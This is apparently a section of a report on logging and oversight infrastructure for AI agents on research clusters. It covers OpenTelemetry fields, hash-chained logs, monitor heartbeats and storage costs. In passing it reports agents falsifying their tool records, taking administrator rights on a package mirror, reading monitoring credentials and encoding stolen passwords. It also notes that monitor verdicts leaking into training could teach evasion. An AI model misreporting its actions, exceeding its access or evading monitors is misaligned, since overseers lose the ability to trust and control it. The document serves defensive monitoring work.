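The standard is unfinished, so its fields may change. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, writes that the project moved its generative-AI fields to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August. The next table compares the fields listed on OpenTelemetry's website in late November 2026 with a research cluster's needs.

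| Record | Nearest field | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Run | Conversation ID | A link to the scheduler's job |
| Checkpoint | Model name | The exact weights and their ancestry |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, random seed, token limit and others | The limit on reasoning |
| Tool call | Tool name, call ID, arguments and result | The result of a failed call |
| Grader result | Evaluation score, label and explanation | The training reward and task solvability |
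| Parent agent, environment version, probe score, credential, context deletion | None | Everything |

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* distinguishes an agent's ID from a conversation's ID. If a developer creates an agent once and runs it a thousand times, every run could have the same agent ID, so an investigator would need the conversation ID to tell the runs apart.

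OpenTelemetry can partly replace the missing parent agent field. It records each operation as a "span", which can point to the span that started it. An investigator could follow these links from a subagent to its parent, but only if the harness passes them on. A subagent that starts through an unusual route may appear as an unrelated agent.

The standard's field for a tool result applies only if the tool ran successfully. For a failure, the standard records a type of error, which might show that the system refused a call but not what the refusal message said. The joint practices treat rejected calls as evidence, so a developer should save the full response.

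The default settings would be a greater problem. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* tells software makers not to record prompts and outputs unless the user opts in, because they are often large and sensitive. Recording tool arguments and results is also optional. A team that never changed the default settings would have model names and token counts for every run, but no record of what the agents had done.

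OpenTelemetry offers two alternatives to this default. Developers can put the text directly in the telemetry, which the project considers suitable for settings such as pre-production environments if the volume is manageable and the storage meets privacy rules. They can also store the text elsewhere and put only a reference in the telemetry, which OpenTelemetry recommends for production systems with large or sensitive data. Separate storage suits a research cluster better, even though the cluster is a pre-production environment, because it holds enormous volumes of text that may include stolen passwords. As of April 2026, OpenTelemetry hadn't documented a common way to write these references.

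Companies can still use the standard, because other parts of OpenTelemetry cover hosts and containers, and developers can add their own fields. But if each company invents its own name for "checkpoint", an outside investigator who works with several of them will have to translate the records first.

### Protecting records from the agents

Complete records are of little use if an agent can falsify them, as some of the July agents did with their tool records. Parnes advises treating an agent's account of what it did as a claim to be checked against the log of the system it acted on.

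For each important tool call, a developer should have a second record from the system that received the request. The package mirror can record downloads, the gateway can record web requests, and a sensor outside the agent's virtual machine can record commands. Software can then compare the two records.

If a transcript shows that an agent downloaded a file at 10:05 but the mirror's log has no matching entry, either the result in the transcript is false or the log has lost an entry. A download that appears in the mirror's log but in no transcript is more worrying, because an agent may have hidden it or someone else may have used the agent's credential. Even when both records list the download, different hashes for the file mean that the agent didn't receive what its transcript shows.

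The receiving system shouldn't be the only place that stores its log. In June 2026, agents obtained administrator rights on OpenAI's package mirror, which may allow someone to change or delete records. The mirror should immediately send each entry to a separate system where it can add entries but not edit or delete them. If an agent later takes over the mirror, the earlier entries will still be safe, though the agent could add false ones from then on.

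A hash chain makes later changes visible. The log system combines each new entry with the previous hash to calculate the next one:

hash of entry n = H(hash of entry n − 1, contents of entry n)

H is a function for which nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same result. If someone changes entry 50 in a log of 1,000, the recalculated hash for that entry no longer matches the stored one. To hide the change, they would have to recalculate all 951 hashes from entry 50 onwards. A person with full control of the log could do that, so the system should regularly copy the latest hash to another organisation or to write-once storage. The chain can't show whether an entry was true when the system wrote it, so the second record is still necessary.

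The harness should also save each tool call before running it. If it waits for the result, an agent that crashes the machine may leave no record of the command that caused the crash. The monitoring system's credentials should be kept outside the cluster's ordinary store of secrets, since the agents of 19 July read OpenAI's sensor credentials along with hundreds of others.

### Alarms for silent monitors

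A monitor that has stopped working produces no alerts, but a working monitor also produces none when it detects no problems. Staff can tell the two apart if the monitor sends a heartbeat, which is a message sent at fixed intervals to show that it is running. A separate service must watch for missing heartbeats and alert staff. The joint practices recommend shutdown policies for monitor outages, according to The Vanguard USA, and a developer needs something like a heartbeat to detect those outages.

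A monitor can keep running while receiving no data. Each heartbeat should therefore confirm that the monitor is running and give the number of runs it has received, for comparison with the scheduler's count.

A program could check the rest of the process by regularly sending a harmless fake violation, perhaps every hour, through the same route as real records and confirming that an alert appears. OpenAI is adding similar "automated probers" to check whether its controls work as intended. On Anthropic's human-feedback platforms, where a setting had disabled the classifiers, one fake dangerous request a day sent with that setting could have shown that they weren't responding.

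Heartbeats can cause false alarms too. Suppose 1,000 monitors each send one message a minute, and the network loses 0.1% of messages at random. The service would miss about 1,440 a day:

1,000 × 1,440 × 0.001 = 1,440

If the service raised an alarm only after three consecutive losses, random faults would cause about one false alarm every two years, and alarms would arrive roughly two minutes later. This estimate assumes that faults are independent, which they rarely are. One broken switch could silence hundreds of monitors at once, so the service should group these alarms and direct staff to the switch.

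### What it costs to store the records

Text is cheap to store. Suppose a cluster carries out a million runs a day, each with a transcript of 100,000 tokens, and a token takes up about 4 bytes:

1,000,000 × 100,000 × 4 bytes = 400 GB a day, or 146 TB a year

The next table compares other records for the same million runs. Its figures for host records are based on assumed values of 1,000 processes started per run and 500 bytes per entry.

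| Record | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript text, stored once | 400 GB | 146 TB |
| Host processes | 500 GB | 183 TB |
| One 2-byte probe score for every token | 200 GB | 73 TB |
| The full context, stored again at each of 100 steps | 20 TB | 7.4 PB |
| One 10,000-value activation vector for every token | 2 PB | 730 PB |

The fourth row results from a simple mistake, logging the model's whole input at every step. The harness sends the model the entire conversation so far each time, so a run that adds 1,000 tokens at each of 100 steps would store the first message 100 times and take up about 50 times as much space as necessary. The harness can instead save each message once and keep a list of the messages that the model received at each step, which also shows any deletions.

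Activations cost far more to store than transcripts. At 16 bits (2 bytes) per value, a vector of 10,000 values takes 20,000 bytes, which is 5,000 times as much as the token's text. A model has many layers and could produce one such vector in each. Assuming storage costs $20 per terabyte a month, a year of transcripts would cost about $2,900 a month to keep, and a year of activations from one layer would cost about $14.6 million a month.

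It therefore makes sense to keep the probe scores and discard the activations. A developer could save more space by keeping only the highest score at each step, which would take 200 MB a day for a single probe. But a better probe invented later couldn't be run on the discarded activations. The developer can closely recreate them by running the saved text through the same checkpoint, if it still has the checkpoint and the exact context. At a terabyte each, 146 checkpoints would take up as much space as a year of transcripts, so staff will have to choose which ones to keep.

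Reading the transcripts costs much more than storing them. At half a cent per thousand tokens, RAND's upper figure for 2024, a monitor that read all 100 billion tokens once would cost $500,000 a day, compared with $2,900 a month for storage. Prices vary widely between models, but the gap is so large that a developer with a limited budget should still store everything, even if its monitors read only part of it. Investigators can search the rest when they have a reason to.

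### Objections to keeping so much

Logging adds little delay to a long run, though researchers may complain that it slows their work. If the harness waits 20 milliseconds to confirm that it has saved each tool call, an hour-long run with 500 calls takes only ten seconds longer. The engineering effort is a more serious problem, because research teams change their harnesses often and every change can break a field that an investigator will later need. Developers can reduce this work by collecting the basic identifiers in the scheduler and the identity service, so that each team doesn't have to write its own logging code.

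A second objection is that nobody will use most of the records, a concern that partly led the US government to withdraw its earlier logging rules. A developer can avoid this by keeping a record only if someone can name a question it would help answer.

Transcripts also contain secrets and personal data. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends keeping the logs but protecting them as archives of sensitive data. Developers also have privacy and data-deletion obligations, which National Law Review advises reconciling with the joint practices before an incident.

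Software can replace each password it recognises with a code calculated from the password and a secret key. The same password always produces the same code, so an investigator can see that two runs used the same password without seeing the password itself. The method fails if the software doesn't recognise the password, for example because an agent has encoded it, as the July agents often did. A developer should assume its transcripts still contain some secrets, and cancel any credential an agent has seen.

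The archive would be an attractive target for thieves. It may contain working exploits, the answers to secret tests, and reasoning that a competitor could use to train its own model. OpenAI considers the reasoning valuable enough that it let Wijk and colleagues publish only 30 excerpts word for word. Capping outgoing data at 100 Mbit/s would protect the archive as a whole, because copying all 146 TB would take 135 days. But a thief could still copy the 1,000 most dangerous transcripts, about 400 MB, in 32 seconds. Access controls therefore matter more than volume limits. Staff should need a stated reason to search across many runs, and agents on the cluster shouldn't have access to the archive.

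The hardest objection to storing a monitor's verdict in the same file as the transcript is that training software may later read both, and the model could learn which behaviour the monitor detects. This is a realistic mistake, since a technical error has already given Anthropic's reward software access to a model's reasoning.

A developer can keep the verdicts in a separate database, linked to the transcripts only by run ID, and deny every training job access to it. Researchers could still read the verdicts to repair faulty tasks. Each verdict could also include a rare string of characters, which staff would search for in new training data to find leaks. A log of the data that the reward software reads would help staff detect errors like Anthropic's. These measures would support what the joint practices call training-safe recovery, because staff could study the verdicts after an incident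 without teaching the model to evade the monitor.

### A smaller set for low-risk jobs

Some jobs don't justify the full set. An example is a small model that answers fixed questions without tools. A developer could keep these records for such jobs:

| Record | Low-risk job |
|---|---|
| Run, agent, checkpoint and credential IDs | Keep all |
| Prompts, outputs and any tool calls or retrieval queries | Keep all |
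| Network, identity and control-plane records | Keep all |
| Writes to shared services | Keep all; there should be none |
| Monitor heartbeats | Keep all |
| Reasoning | Delete after 90 days unless there has been an alert |
| Host records | Keep only gains in privilege |
| Probe scores | Keep only the highest score in each run |

The first two rows include everything on the Cloud Security Alliance's minimum list. Most of the saving comes from the host records, which in the earlier example take up more space than the transcripts. Deleting the reasoning saves little money but reduces the amount of sensitive text that a thief could find. However, the reasoning may be gone by the time an incident is discovered, since Anthropic needed more than 90 days to find some of its incidents.

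The developer should base a job's risk level on what the job can access, because its subject matter is a poor guide to risk. The OpenAI agent with the spreadsheet task had access to a command shell and a shared service that accepted its files, so this rule would have required the full set of records for that job.

A job can also become riskier while running. A blocked connection, an unexpected write or a gain in privilege should automatically switch the job to full logging. To keep a record of what happened just before the switch, the cluster could store detailed host records of every job for a week, then delete those of low-risk jobs that raised no alert. Even if all million runs were low-risk and raised no alert, the temporary store would hold only about 3.5 TB.
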